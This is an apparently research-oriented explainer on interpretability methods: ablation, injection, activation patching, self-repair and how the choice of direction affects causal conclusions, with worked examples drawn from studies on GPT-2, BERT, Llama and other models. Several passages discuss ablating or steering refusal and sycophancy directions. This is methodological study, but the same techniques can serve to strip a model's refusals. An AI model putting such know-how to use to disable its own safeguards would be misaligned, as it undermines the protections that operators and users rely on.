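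Making the two class means equal doesn't remove all information about the concept either. As *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes, a linear score can still rank one class above the other. If a score is 0 on every neutral prompt and 1, 1, 1 and −3 on four concept prompts, both means are 0, but three of the four concept prompts score higher than every neutral one. Nonlinear information can also survive. If a score is 0 on every neutral prompt, 1 on half the concept prompts and −1 on the other half, the means are again equal, but the squared score is 0 on every neutral prompt and 1 on every concept prompt. MLPs in later layers can compute functions of this kind.

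Later layers can recover much of what researchers erase. When Elazar and colleagues erased coarse parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on the layers above lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy relative to the unmodified model. They lost 17 to 46 points when the erasure was at a higher layer. The pattern reversed when the word to be predicted was hidden. After erasure at the second layer, no probe on a later layer got above 42.1% accuracy. Presumably, BERT could recover the part of speech from the word itself when it was visible, but had to infer it from context when it was hidden.

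A model can recover erased information by the next attention step. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) used LEACE on a model of astronomical data to erase a measure of how far an object extends in space. After the next attention step, a linear probe explained 90.9% of the variance in that measure, compared with 91.2% without erasure. This shows that the information was available again, but not whether the model recomputed the original representation or formed a different one.

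### Self-repair

Later parts of a network can also respond to an ablation by restoring some of the lost output, which researchers call self-repair. They first noticed it in GPT-2 small, on sentences where the model must supply one of two names. When they ablated the attention heads that normally supply the name, other heads partly took over. In 2023, researchers ablated entire layers of a larger model, Chinchilla 7B, and found that other layers compensated. They named this the Hydra effect.

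Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair, which is how much later parts of a model compensate when an attention head is ablated. They ablated individual heads on ordinary text by replacing each head's output with its output on unrelated text, using a million tokens for most of the smaller models. A head's direct effect is the amount its own output adds to the score of the correct next token. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, later parts of the model must have made up the other 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families, though it was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. In some cases the model overcompensated, and the correct token scored higher than before the ablation.

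About 30% of it may come from the final rescaling of the residual stream. Ablation tends to shorten the activation, and projecting out a direction always does unless the component along it is already zero. Rescaling the shortened activation to a standard size then amplifies whatever is left. In the three-entry example, ablation turns (2, 1, 3), which has length √14 ≈ 3.74, into (0.8, −0.6, 3), which has length √10 ≈ 3.16. If rescaling follows immediately, everything perpendicular to v ends up 18% larger than it would have been without the ablation.

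Rushing and Nanda also traced some of the repair to MLP neurons that normally cancel part of what earlier heads write. These neurons cancel less when the head is ablated. Only a few were active on any one prompt, and different prompts activated different neurons. Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair has a single mechanism.

### Every ablation as a dose

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that there is a common mechanism, and that earlier studies missed it because they did not choose the doses their ablations delivered. They asked four instruction-tuned models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B) whether short factual statements were true or false. The statements came in pairs, one true and one false, that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, they found one or two neurons, the core, that accounted for 53–57% of the model's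 preference for the correct answer.

They then defined a scale for any replacement of a core neuron's activation. Let a be its activation on the prompt and a′ its activation on the partner prompt. The midpoint is m = (a + a′)/2 and the difference is Δ = a′ − a. Replacing the activation with a value c is a dose of

λ = 2(m − c)/Δ

At λ = +1 the neuron keeps its own activation, at 0 it takes the midpoint between that and its activation on the partner prompt, and at −1 it takes the partner value. Values of λ below −1 move the activation past the partner value. Their coordinate is the activation of a single neuron, which scales a fixed vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream, but the same arithmetic applies to a component h·v.

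In the earlier case, the concept prompt has a component of 15 and its neutral partner has 12, so m = 13.5 and Δ = −3. Ablation sets c = 0, which corresponds to λ = 2 × 13.5/(−3) = −9 on this axis.

| Component replaced by | Change on the concept prompt | Change as a multiple of the contrast | λ on the concept prompt | λ on the neutral prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint, 13.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
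| Neutral mean, 12 | −3 | 1 | −1 | +1 |
| Zero (ablation) | −15 | 5 | −9 | +9 |

Replacement by the neutral mean leaves the neutral prompt at its natural value, but ablation moves it eight units, to +9.

Other common ablations also give uncontrolled doses. Replacing an activation with the average over a balanced dataset gives λ = 0 on average, but the dose can be large on pairs with a small difference, and Ahmad and colleagues observed values as far out as 5.1. Replacing it with the activation from a random statement gives a dose near +1 if that statement has the same answer and near −1 if the answer is opposite. They attribute much of the apparent noise in self-repair to variation in the dose.

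To see how the rest of the network responds, they set the core to a chosen dose and then, in the same modified model, replaced the activation of one later unit (a neuron, or a direction taken from a layer's weights) with its value on the partner prompt. The unit's contribution E is how much this second replacement reduces the preference for the correct answer. A positive E means that the unit supports the answer, and a negative E that it opposes it. Between λ = −1 and λ = +1, they found that E roughly follows a straight line,

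E = own + γλ

where "own" is the unit's contribution when the core is at its midpoint, and γ measures how strongly the unit responds to the core. Units with a positive γ are relays, which pass the core's signal on. Those with a negative γ are counterweights, which oppose it.

One counterweight in Mistral has own = −0.404 and γ = −0.399 on true statements. In the unmodified model, the line gives E = −0.404 − 0.399 ≈ −0.80, so the neuron works against the correct answer. At the midpoint E is about −0.40, and at λ = −1 it is about zero. Larger doses made E positive. The intermediate doses suggest that the neuron responded to the core in the same way throughout, and that its opposition to the correct answer weakened as the core's signal did. If we compared only the intact model with a heavily ablated one, the neuron would seem to compensate for the ablation.

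Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later units, and 68 had a slope reliably different from zero (52 counterweights and 16 relays). They describe these 68 as following the law, but that criterion doesn't test whether the response is linear. The better evidence for linearity comes from doses they held out. They fitted each line at λ = +1, 0 and −1 and used it to predict the results at +½ and −½. The lines explained 91% of the variance in Llama, 90% in Qwen, 80% in Gemma and 65% in Mistral. A curve fitted through the same three points had about a sixth of the squared error, so the response is smooth but only approximately linear.

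The law also held for seven of ten later heads in GPT-2 small on the task with two names, and all seven were counterweights. The strongest by far (γ = −0.886) was a head that earlier researchers had found to suppress whichever token the model is about to predict.

The law holds only over a narrow range. Beyond λ = −1 most responses level off and the line no longer fits, so it can't be used to predict the effect of an ablation at λ = −9. The four larger models were tested on only one task, with two possible answers read from a single token. The researchers selected the later units because their weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity, so the ratio of counterweights to relays may not hold elsewhere. The results also do not rule out components that become active only after an ablation. Ahmad and colleagues conjecture that the same account might explain why some behaviour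 survives the ablation of a refusal direction, but they did not test this.

They also found that rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the change in the units they checked. This is compatible with the earlier estimate of 30%, because they replaced the core's activation with values from the opposite answer, and unlike deletion, that doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream.

### What an ablation result supports

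If a behaviour disappears when we ablate v, setting the component to zero at those layers was enough to disrupt it on those prompts. To support the stronger claim that the behaviour needs the concept, the dose must also have been comparable to the contrast. In the case of 15 and 12, we can follow up by replacing the component with 12 instead of zero. If the behaviour still disappears, and neutral prompts are unaffected, the extra shift from 12 to 0 cannot be responsible.

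Even then, v may have carried something besides the concept. Elazar and colleagues tested this by giving the erased label back to BERT as an extra input and retraining the final step. For coarse parts of speech, accuracy recovered fully, to 97.3%, as expected if losing the label had caused the drop. For dependency labels, it recovered only from 7.1% to 73.8%, so the erasure must have removed other useful information too.

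If the behaviour survives, the first thing to check is how much the ablation changed the activations. If their component along the direction was already near zero on the concept prompts, the ablation hardly changed anything. If the change was large enough, later layers may have rebuilt the concept from information the projection missed, a mechanism that was suppressing the behaviour may have weakened, or a second pathway may have been producing the behaviour all along. Any of these could also explain why the clarifying questions survived ablation in Jalal-Kamali's experiment.

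If the behaviour survives ablation, that is good evidence that it doesn't depend on v, provided the ablation removed at least the full contrast at every layer and a new probe near the output can no longer recover the concept. If the probe can still recover the concept, we can conclude only that the behaviour doesn't depend on v at the places where we removed it.

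## Redundant routes, thresholds and the choice of prompt

Injection and ablation can give opposite results for a direction v even if v is exactly right and both doses are reasonable. Later layers combine the component along v with the rest of the activation, and how they do so determines what each test can detect.

### Two routes to one output

Let A be the component of the activation along v, and let B be another source of the same behaviour, such as a second direction or an attention head. Suppose both are 0 on a neutral prompt and 1 on a concept prompt, so the contrast along v is 1. The output runs from 0 (concept absent) to 1 (concept fully present).

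Injection and ablation can disagree when a network has redundant routes to the same output. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, imagines a model in which neuron A detects geography terms, neuron B detects political terms, and either can make the model predict a country name. Injecting A into a neutral prompt gives A = 1 and B = 0, and the model predicts a country name. Ablating A on a prompt that activates both neurons leaves A = 0 and B = 1, and the model still predicts a country name, so A's direction passes the injection test but fails the ablation test.

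In other networks the output requires both routes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of "Nobel Peace", which a model should complete with "Prize" only if it has registered both words. In such a network, injecting A into a neutral prompt has no effect because B is missing, while ablating A from a concept prompt removes the behaviour. These results are the opposite of those in a network where either route is enough, although v is equally a cause in both.

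A network can produce either pattern by adding the two routes and applying a threshold. If clip(x) limits x to the range from 0 to 1, clip(A + B) responds to either route, while clip(A + B − 1) responds only to both together. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) gives the first as 1 − ReLU(1 − A − B), which is equivalent for inputs of 0 and 1. ReLU is a common neural-network function that turns negative numbers into zero. If the routes add without a threshold, as in (A + B)/2, the two tests agree.

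| Edit | A, B | Either suffices | Both required | Additive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral prompt, no edit | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Add 1 to A on the neutral prompt | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Concept prompt, no edit | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Subtract 1 from A on the concept prompt | 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Add 2 to A on the neutral prompt | 2, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Subtract 2 from A on the concept prompt | −1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

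The last two rows show that a dose of twice the contrast removes the differences between the networks. Adding 2 makes up for the missing B, and subtracting 2 cancels the B that is still there, so both tests pass in all three networks. Both injections and ablations can easily be larger than this. Agreement between the tests therefore says little about how v combines with other routes unless both doses are close to one contrast. (Some networks would resist any overdose. If the output were A × B, no amount of A could replace a missing B.)

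### Noising and denoising

The same problem arises in activation patching, a technique that replaces an activation with the value it had on another prompt. Researchers run the model on a "clean" prompt, which produces the behaviour, and on a "corrupted" prompt, which doesn't. Denoising inserts a clean activation into the corrupted run to see whether the behaviour returns, while noising inserts a corrupted activation into the clean run to see whether it breaks.

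Suppose we treat the concept prompt as clean and the neutral prompt as corrupted, and patch only the component along v. Denoising then adds the difference between the two prompts' components to the neutral prompt's activation, and noising subtracts it from the concept prompt's activation. These operations are injection and ablation with the dose fixed at that difference. Noising is the same as ordinary ablation only when the neutral prompt's component is zero. Heimersheim and Nanda show that when there are two routes to an output, denoising detects both if either is sufficient, and noising detects both if the output requires both, so the result of one test does not imply the result of the other.

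Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, give the exact size of the disagreement. Write Y(p, q) for the output when A has its value from prompt p and everything else has its value from prompt q, with c for the concept prompt and n for the neutral one. The denoising effect is Y(c, n) − Y(n, n), and the noising effect is Y(c, c) − Y(n, c). Noising minus denoising is the interaction:

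INT = Y(c, c) − Y(n, c) − Y(c, n) + Y(n, n)

In the table above, INT is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 if either route suffices, 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 if the output requires both, and 0 if the routes add, as they do whenever the later layers respond linearly. When the later layers respond nonlinearly, three quantities limit the size of INT: how far A moves between the two prompts, how far everything else moves, and how sharply the response of the later layers curves.

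Both patterns occur in GPT-2 small on one task. Given a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should answer "Mary". Vaidyanathan and colleagues used 1,000 such prompts, each paired with a corrupted version in which no name repeated, and measured how much higher the model scored the right name than the wrong one. Denoising one of the heads that copy the right name to the output raised this difference by 2.575, more than denoising any other head did. Noising the same head lowered it by only 0.294. Nine heads that help detect the repeated name showed the opposite pattern. Denoising any one of them did almost nothing, but when the model's 144 heads were ranked by the effect of noising each one, all nine were in the top 26.

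Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, checked the two-route interpretation more directly on the same task and model. They sorted connections between components by whether noising, denoising or both had detected them, then removed one or two connections into the same component. When only denoising had detected the connections, removing one had little effect. When only noising had detected them, removing one did about as much damage as removing two. When both methods had detected them, removing two did significantly more damage than removing one. The redundant connections came almost entirely from components with the same function, and the jointly required ones usually came from components with different functions.

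Strict redundancy may still be uncommon. Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had demonstrated a case in a large language model where several causes are active at once and each is enough alone, because effects usually add. The later results come close, but GPT-2 small is not a large model, and noising the copying head still had a measurable effect. Chen and colleagues also found that additive connections contributed significantly more to the output than the other two kinds.

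A disagreement between the tests shows that A interacts with something but doesn't identify it. Ablating a suspected B and then testing A again checks for the interaction directly. In Vaidyanathan and colleagues' experiment, ablating the main copying heads changed the effects of three heads that looked like backups by at most 0.02, but it raised the effect of another head, a real backup, from 0.05 to 0.31. Ahmad and colleagues found a related interaction in models with two core neurons. Disturbing both neurons affected more of the later units than disturbing either alone. At low doses, the combined response was also larger than the sum of the separate responses, whereas it would have equalled that sum if the two influences were independent.

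### A threshold on a single route

The tests can disagree even with only one route. Suppose the output depends only on x, the component along v, and equals σ(2(x − 3)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). This is an S-shaped curve that crosses 0.5 at x = 3. Let x be 0 on neutral prompts and 8 on concept prompts.

Injecting 4 into a neutral prompt raises x from 0 to 4 and the output from 0.002 to 0.88. Removing 3 from a concept prompt lowers x from 8 to 5 but leaves the output at 0.98. Only x affects the output, yet these results look just like redundancy. Removing 5 would lower the output to 0.5, and removing all 8 would lower it to 0.002.

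A true ablation removes all 8 where we apply it, but the effective reduction is smaller if later layers restore part of the component or if v is slightly misaligned.

A threshold can also produce the reverse disagreement. If x is 4 on concept prompts, the output starts at 0.88, and subtracting 2 from x lowers the output to 0.12. Injecting 2 into a neutral prompt raises x from 0 to 2 and also brings the output to 0.12. The edits are the same size and end at the same point, but the ablation lowers the output by 0.76 and the injection raises it by only 0.12. An experimenter who counted only large effects would conclude that v is necessary but not sufficient.

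Measuring the effect differently sometimes removes the disagreement. If the output is a probability p, its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), equal 2(x − 3), so each unit of dose changes the log-odds by 2 whatever the starting value of x. With two possible answers, the log-odds are the difference between their scores before the softmax. Heimersheim and Nanda trust this measure most. They point out that adding 2 to one score can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the baseline.

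Using the difference in scores helps only if the softmax causes the saturation. If a neuron in the middle of the network saturates, the final scores will too. The difference can also mislead when the model starts out favouring the wrong answer. Any damage that makes its predictions more uniform then shifts the difference towards the right answer, so each score is worth checking separately.

### The choice of neutral prompt

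The usual comparison injects into a neutral prompt and ablates from a concept prompt, so it changes both the operation and the prompt. The choice of neutral prompt matters because it sets the value of B during injection. In the network that requires both routes, suppose we choose a neutral prompt on which A = 0 and B = 1. Adding 1 to A then raises the output from 0 to 1, and subtracting 1 from A on the concept prompt lowers it from 1 to 0. The two tests now agree because we changed the neutral prompt.

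This effect is large in practice. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked GPT-2 small's attention heads by noising and by denoising, then correlated the two rankings. The correlation was 0.996 on a grammar task in which the paired prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. On the task with two names, it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the names and 0.509 when it used names that didn't repeat. In the larger GPT-2 medium, the correlation for non-repeating names was only 0.15.

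Patching detects only what differs between the two prompts, so making neutral prompts as similar as possible to concept prompts can hide relevant parts of the computation. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" can reveal where the model distinguishes the two people, but not what makes it answer with a country. The same problem arises in the names task. Swapping the names leaves one of them repeated, so if these prompts were used for noising, four of the heads that help detect repetition would fall out of the top 26. One of the four ranks second when the corrupted names don't repeat.

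Prompts also differ in how much of the concept they already evoke. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) describes injections for 150 concepts, tested with 50 prompts on three small models. The range of doses that worked varied greatly between concepts and somewhat less between prompts. Some prompts produced the concept without any injection. For example, a request to summarise an academic paper already produced a formal, academic tone. An experiment that treated such a prompt as neutral would have no room to detect an increase.

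### A crossed design

We can separate the effect of the operation from the effect of the prompt by injecting and ablating the direction on both neutral prompts and concept prompts. Mueller recommends injecting a component when it is inactive as well as ablating it when it is active. Using both operations on both sets of prompts adds injection into concept prompts and ablation from neutral prompts.

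Since ablation is also a dose along v, the experiment measures how the output varies with a signed dose, giving one curve for each prompt set. We first measure the contrast on held-out prompts. We then add and subtract the same multiples of it (say a quarter, a half, one and two) on every prompt, at the same layer and token positions. We also include full ablation as one more point and record its actual dose. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest keeping the dose below the level at which the output degenerates or stops depending on the prompt.

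The table gives the predictions for doses up to about one contrast, with additive routes for comparison. "Rises" and "falls" refer to how strongly the output shows the concept.

| Structure | Add to neutral | Add to concept | Subtract from concept | Subtract from neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive routes | Rises | Rises | Falls | Falls, if the measure can go lower |
| Redundancy (either route suffices) | Rises | No change | No change | No change |
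| Joint requirement (both routes required) | No change | Little change | Falls | No change |
| Saturation (concept prompts far above a threshold) | Rises once the dose crosses the threshold | No change | No change at small doses, then falls | No change |
| Generic disturbance | Text changes, but the concept doesn't appear | Falls | Falls | Text changes, but the concept doesn't appear |

If injecting a direction into a neutral prompt fails to produce the concept, but ablating it from a concept prompt reduces the concept, the model may need the direction together with something else, or the interventions may disrupt the model generally. Injecting the direction into the concept prompt distinguishes these explanations. This should weaken the concept if the interventions are disruptive, but not if the model uses the direction.

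Redundancy and saturation have the same effect at small doses, but larger doses can distinguish them. With saturation, the concept disappears before the component reaches its neutral value, whereas with redundancy it survives even at that value. Doses beyond one contrast no longer distinguish the two, because a large enough negative dose can also cancel the second route.

Generic disturbances can affect the outcome an experiment measures. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) reports that injecting a random direction at strength 16 lowered the rate of the target outcome, the label SOCIAL, by 6.58 percentage points. Relative to the random direction, the learned direction raised the rate by 23.70 points with a positive dose and lowered it by 17.78 with a negative one, opposite effects that a generic disturbance wouldn't explain.

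Results will not always match a single row. If two routes are each strong enough to saturate the same neuron, removing either leaves the output high, and the threshold shows only when both are removed. Averaging over prompts can also hide how the routes combine. If either route suffices but B is active on only half of the concept prompts, ablating A halves the average output, just as it would if the routes were additive. Results for individual prompts would distinguish the two cases, because the output would disappear on some prompts and stay the same on others.

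### What sufficiency and necessity depend on

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) follows the usual convention for patching, treating noising as a test of necessity and denoising as a test of sufficiency. Heimersheim and Nanda use the narrower terms "necessary to maintain" and "sufficient to restore" the behaviour, and tie each result to the prompt distribution used.

The examples above show why the narrower wording is better. When the output requires both routes, a dose of one contrast of A is sufficient on a neutral prompt only if B is active. A dose of two is sufficient even without B. When either route suffices, A is necessary only on prompts where B is inactive.

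The labels also depend on the layer. In the "Nobel Peace" example, an attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the second layer raises the score for "Prize" when both words are present. Denoising the head's output alone restores nothing, because the word "Peace" is still missing. Denoising the neuron restores the answer, because its clean activation reflects both words. An injection can therefore succeed after the routes combine even though an injection into any single route earlier would fail.

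Neuroscientists had a similar problem. They treated lesions as evidence that a brain region was necessary for a function and activation as evidence that it was sufficient, and hoped to combine the two to find the region responsible. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* says they had to revise this hope because different neural systems can produce the same behaviour, and there may be no region that is both necessary and sufficient.

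An experiment can support the claim that subtracting one contrast along v at layer 20 stops refusals on the prompts tested. The claim that v is necessary for refusal is stronger, because it also covers prompts on which another route might be active.

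## How the direction was learned

A direction learned from data only approximates the one a model uses. Injection tolerates a poor approximation much better than ablation does, so the same v can pass the injection test and fail the ablation test.

### A partly correct direction

Let c be a unit vector along the axis that later layers respond to, and let ρ = c·v be the cosine similarity between c and the learned direction. We can split v into a part along c and a part along some unit vector u perpendicular to c:

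v = ρc + √(1 − ρ²) u

Injecting αv raises the component along c by αρ. If ρ = 0.5, this is half the increase that injecting αc would produce, so injecting 2αv would produce the full increase.

Ablation has no α to turn up. Suppose the activation is h = sc. Its component along v is sρ, so ablation subtracts sρv, which lowers the component along c by sρ². The component left along c is

s(1 − ρ²)

Ablating v removes a fraction ρ² of the concept, where ρ is the cosine between v and the concept direction c. The cosine is squared because it affects both how much of v ablation subtracts and how much of that lies along c. With ρ = 0.5, ablation leaves 75% of the concept in place. Projecting out v a second time changes nothing, because the component along v is already zero.

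| Cosine ρ between v and c | Injection dose equivalent to a dose of 1 along c | Share of the component along c left by ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 19% |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 36% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 75% |
| 0.25 | 4 | 94% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 99% |

Ablating a direction that has a cosine of 0.9 with the model's own axis for a concept still leaves almost a fifth of the concept, and removing 90% of it requires a cosine of about 0.95. The refusal vectors that Cheng and colleagues compared had pairwise cosines of only 0.10 to 0.42, yet all of them worked when injected. If one of them were exactly the model's own axis, ablating another would leave 82–99% of the component along that axis.

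The later layers determine whether the remainder is enough to sustain the behaviour. In the earlier S-shaped curve, the output is σ(2(x − 3)), and x is 0 on neutral prompts and 8 on concept prompts. If x is now the component along c and ρ = 0.5, injecting α = 8 on a neutral prompt raises x from 0 to 4 and the output to 0.88. Ablation on a concept prompt lowers x from 8 to 6, and the output stays above 0.99.

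Raising α increases movement along u as well as along c. At ρ = 0.5, a dose of 2 moves the activation by 1 along c and by 1.73 along u, so most of the movement is unrelated to the concept. If later layers also respond to u, the text may change in other ways or become incoherent before the concept appears.

### A direction that includes a confound

The error in v can also come from a confound in the training prompts. Suppose the concept prompts are more formal than the neutral ones, and let q be a unit vector for formality, perpendicular to c. If neutral prompts average 0 along both axes and concept prompts average 1 along c and 1.73 along q, the mean difference has length 2. Normalizing it gives v = 0.5c + 0.87q, so again ρ = 0.5.

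Injecting αv raises the component along c by α/2 on every prompt. The effect of ablation depends on how formal the test prompt is:

| Concept prompt | Component along q | Component along v | Component along c before ablation | Component along c after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As formal as the training prompts | 1.73 | 2.00 | 1 | 0 |
| As formal as the neutral prompts | 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.75 |
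| Very informal | −2 | −1.23 | 1 | 1.62 |

On the formal prompt, ablation removes the concept completely even though v consists mostly of formality. The prompt's formality increases the activation's component along v, so ablation subtracts enough to make up for the low cosine. On the very informal prompt, the component along v is negative, so ablation adds 1.23v and strengthens the concept from 1 to about 1.6.

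This can happen even on the prompts used to learn v. If neutral prompts averaged −3.73 along q and concept prompts averaged −2, the mean difference would be the same as before, but ablating v would move both averages to 1.62 along c. Replacing the component along v with its neutral mean would avoid this.

That replacement doesn't help when the test prompts lack the confound, as in the second row of the table. We can check for this by ablating v on both formal and informal concept prompts. If the ablation works only on the formal ones, v probably contains formality.

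### Probe directions and mean differences

The direction that detects a concept best can differ from the direction in which the concept moves the activation. Suppose an activation has two entries. The first is the concept plus noise, and the second is the same noise alone. The concept changes only the first entry, so the mean difference is (1, 0). But a probe can recover the concept exactly by subtracting the second entry from the first, so its direction is (1, −1), or (0.71, −0.71) at length 1.

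If later layers respond only to the first entry, ablating the probe's direction leaves half of the concept, because ρ = 0.71. If they also subtract the noise, injecting a vector along the probe's direction works better than injecting one of equal length along the mean difference. Experiments are needed to determine which case is closer to the truth.

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* describes an experiment that tested a whole family of directions between the two:

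w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Here Δμ is the mean difference, Σ is the covariance of the activations within each class, and I is the identity matrix. As λ grows, the formula corrects less for noise and its direction approaches that of the mean difference. If the noise in the two-entry example has variance 1, the formula gives the direction of (1 + λ, −1), which is (1, −1) at λ = 0, (2, −1) at λ = 1, and close to (1, 0) when λ is large. The direction at λ = 0 is called the Fisher discriminant.

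The researchers computed this family for truthfulness and sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They measured how well each direction separated new examples and how strongly injecting it changed the output. For truthfulness, the output measure was the model's preference for a true answer over the best false one, and for sentiment it was the odds of positive words over negative ones. To keep a direction from scoring higher just by disturbing the model more, they compared all directions for a given model and concept at the same KL divergence on neutral sentences, which ranged from 0.0013 to 0.0028 nats across models and concepts.

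Detection worked best when λ was about one to three times the average within-class variance. With λ equal to that average, a random example with the concept scored higher than one without it 96–98% of the time, compared with 60–89% for the mean difference. Injection worked best at larger λ, where the direction is closer to the mean difference. In a sweep over ten layers, injection favored larger λ than detection in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. In 55 of those 59, the best ranges for detection and injection did not overlap.

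For truthfulness, the best probe direction had only 21–64% of the mean difference's effect. The αρ formula explains much of this gap. If only movement along the mean difference matters, a direction's effect is its dose (α) multiplied by its cosine with the mean difference (ρ). The directions at the probe end of the family had cosines of 0.25–0.46, so they would have needed doses two to four times as large to match the mean difference's effect, but the limit on KL divergence allowed doses only 1.3–1.5 times as large. The formula's predictions correlated with the measured effects at 0.91 or higher in all six combinations of model and concept, though in Gemma they were consistently too low. The researchers attribute this to a large component of Gemma's mean difference that is useful neither for detecting the concept nor for steering the model.

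The sentiment results depended more on the setup. At first the best probe directions steered about as well as the mean difference, and an intermediate direction did 27–56% better. But the probe used long reviews, while the injections used short extracts. When the researchers used the same text for both, the intermediate direction's advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen. The ordering of the best ranges stayed the same, though a probe-like direction isn't always worse. For truthfulness in Gemma, with matched texts, the direction at the average variance steered 1.3 times as strongly as the mean difference, mainly because the mean difference had become much weaker. For a third concept, whether the model could answer a question, the probe direction had 73–100% of the mean difference's effect.

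When the researchers learned both kinds of direction in one model and moved them to another with a linear map, probes kept 81–91% of the target model's above-chance detection performance, while mean differences kept 44–93% of its steering effect. So good detection in a second model is weak evidence that an intervention will work there.

These results cover only three models, and the researchers steered by addition and rotation but did not try ablation. They had fewer examples than the activations have dimensions, so the small-λ end of the family is not a true Fisher discriminant. If the mean difference is the axis the models use, the cosines of 0.25–0.46 imply that ablating a probe-end direction would leave 79–94% of the concept, but nobody has checked this in these models.

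### Directions that steer but fail on ablation

An independent researcher compared steering with ablation in 2026, in work that has not been peer reviewed. The experiments covered four model families and two behaviours, refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The researcher learned each direction in two ways, by taking a mean difference and by using logistic regression, a standard method for training a linear probe.

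Every direction steered the model, in the sense that subtracting larger multiples of it steadily reduced the behaviour. Ablation was much less reliable:

| Model and behaviour | Ablating the mean difference | Ablating the logistic-regression direction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, refusal | Worked | Worked |
| Gemma-2, refusal | Raised refusals by 3 percentage points | Worked |
| Llama-3, sycophancy | Worked | No effect |
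| Mistral-7B, refusal | Failed | Failed at three of four training checkpoints |

Steering and ablation were both meant to reduce the behaviour, so the usual difference between neutral and concept prompts can't explain why their results disagree. Neither method of learning the direction was consistently better. The mean-difference direction for Mistral separated the two classes no better than chance, so it is unsurprising that ablating it failed.

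The researcher's explanation is a confound, like formality in the example above. To test this, they found the direction along which prompts varied most within each class, projected it out, and recomputed the mean difference. They call this step whitening. In the example, if formality is the direction of greatest variation, whitening removes q from the mean difference and leaves c. The cosine between the old and new directions would be 0.5.

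In Gemma-2 this cosine was 0.54. The new direction lowered refusals by 17 points, whereas the old one had raised them by 3, as the confound explanation predicts. In Mistral the cosine was 0.12. For sycophancy in Llama-3 it was 1.00, and whitening made no difference. For refusal in Llama-3 it was at least 0.92, and whitening made the ablation slightly less effective, presumably because whitening also removed some of the concept.

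The researcher proposes using the whitened direction whenever the cosine is below 0.80. This rule selected a direction that worked on ablation in 17 of 22 cases, and correctly indicated that neither direction worked in the other five. But the researcher chose the threshold using the same data, and is least confident that it will carry over to other behaviours. They also acknowledge that later layers may compensate for an ablation. The 3-point rise in Gemma-2 is small, and replacing the component with its neutral mean instead of zero would help show whether the choice of zero contributed to the rise.

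A direction can pass both ablation and injection without being the one that carries the signal. The researcher therefore goes too far in treating ablation as the only one of these tests that can prove a direction has a causal role.

### Passing both tests with the wrong direction

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, built a small network that shows how this can happen. It computes three hidden activations from an input x, h = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The third entry carries the signal. The first entry also varies with the input, but it is disconnected, meaning that the output does not depend on it. The second entry is dormant, meaning that it is zero for every input, although changing it would change the output.

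The direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 mixes the disconnected entry with the dormant one. Suppose we run the network on an input of 1 and replace the component along v with its value for an input of 5. This adds (2, 2, 0) to the activation (1, 0, 1) and gives (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5.

The direction v passes both an injection test and an ablation test. Injecting αv raises the second entry by α/√2 and the output by √2α. For an input of 4, ablation turns (4, 0, 4) into (2, −2, 4), and the output falls from 4 to 2 × (−2) + 4 = 0. Yet v has no component along the third entry, which still holds the full signal after ablation. The output falls because the disconnected first entry determines the size of the edit, and the resulting change in the dormant second entry lowers the output by enough to cancel the signal.

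Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small on the task with two names. They looked for a direction that encodes which name came first, both in the residual stream after layer 8 and in the activations inside that layer's MLP. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output as intended. The MLP has 3,072 internal activations but only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation space are disconnected from its output.

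The table shows how much each patch reduced the right name's lead in score over the wrong one. A reduction above 100% means the wrong name scored higher on average.

| What was patched | MLP activations | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Full activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, patching one direction had a much larger effect than patching the full activation, and most of that effect depended on the disconnected part. Such directions could still be found after the MLP's weights were replaced with random matrices, so finding one provides little evidence about what the MLP had learned.

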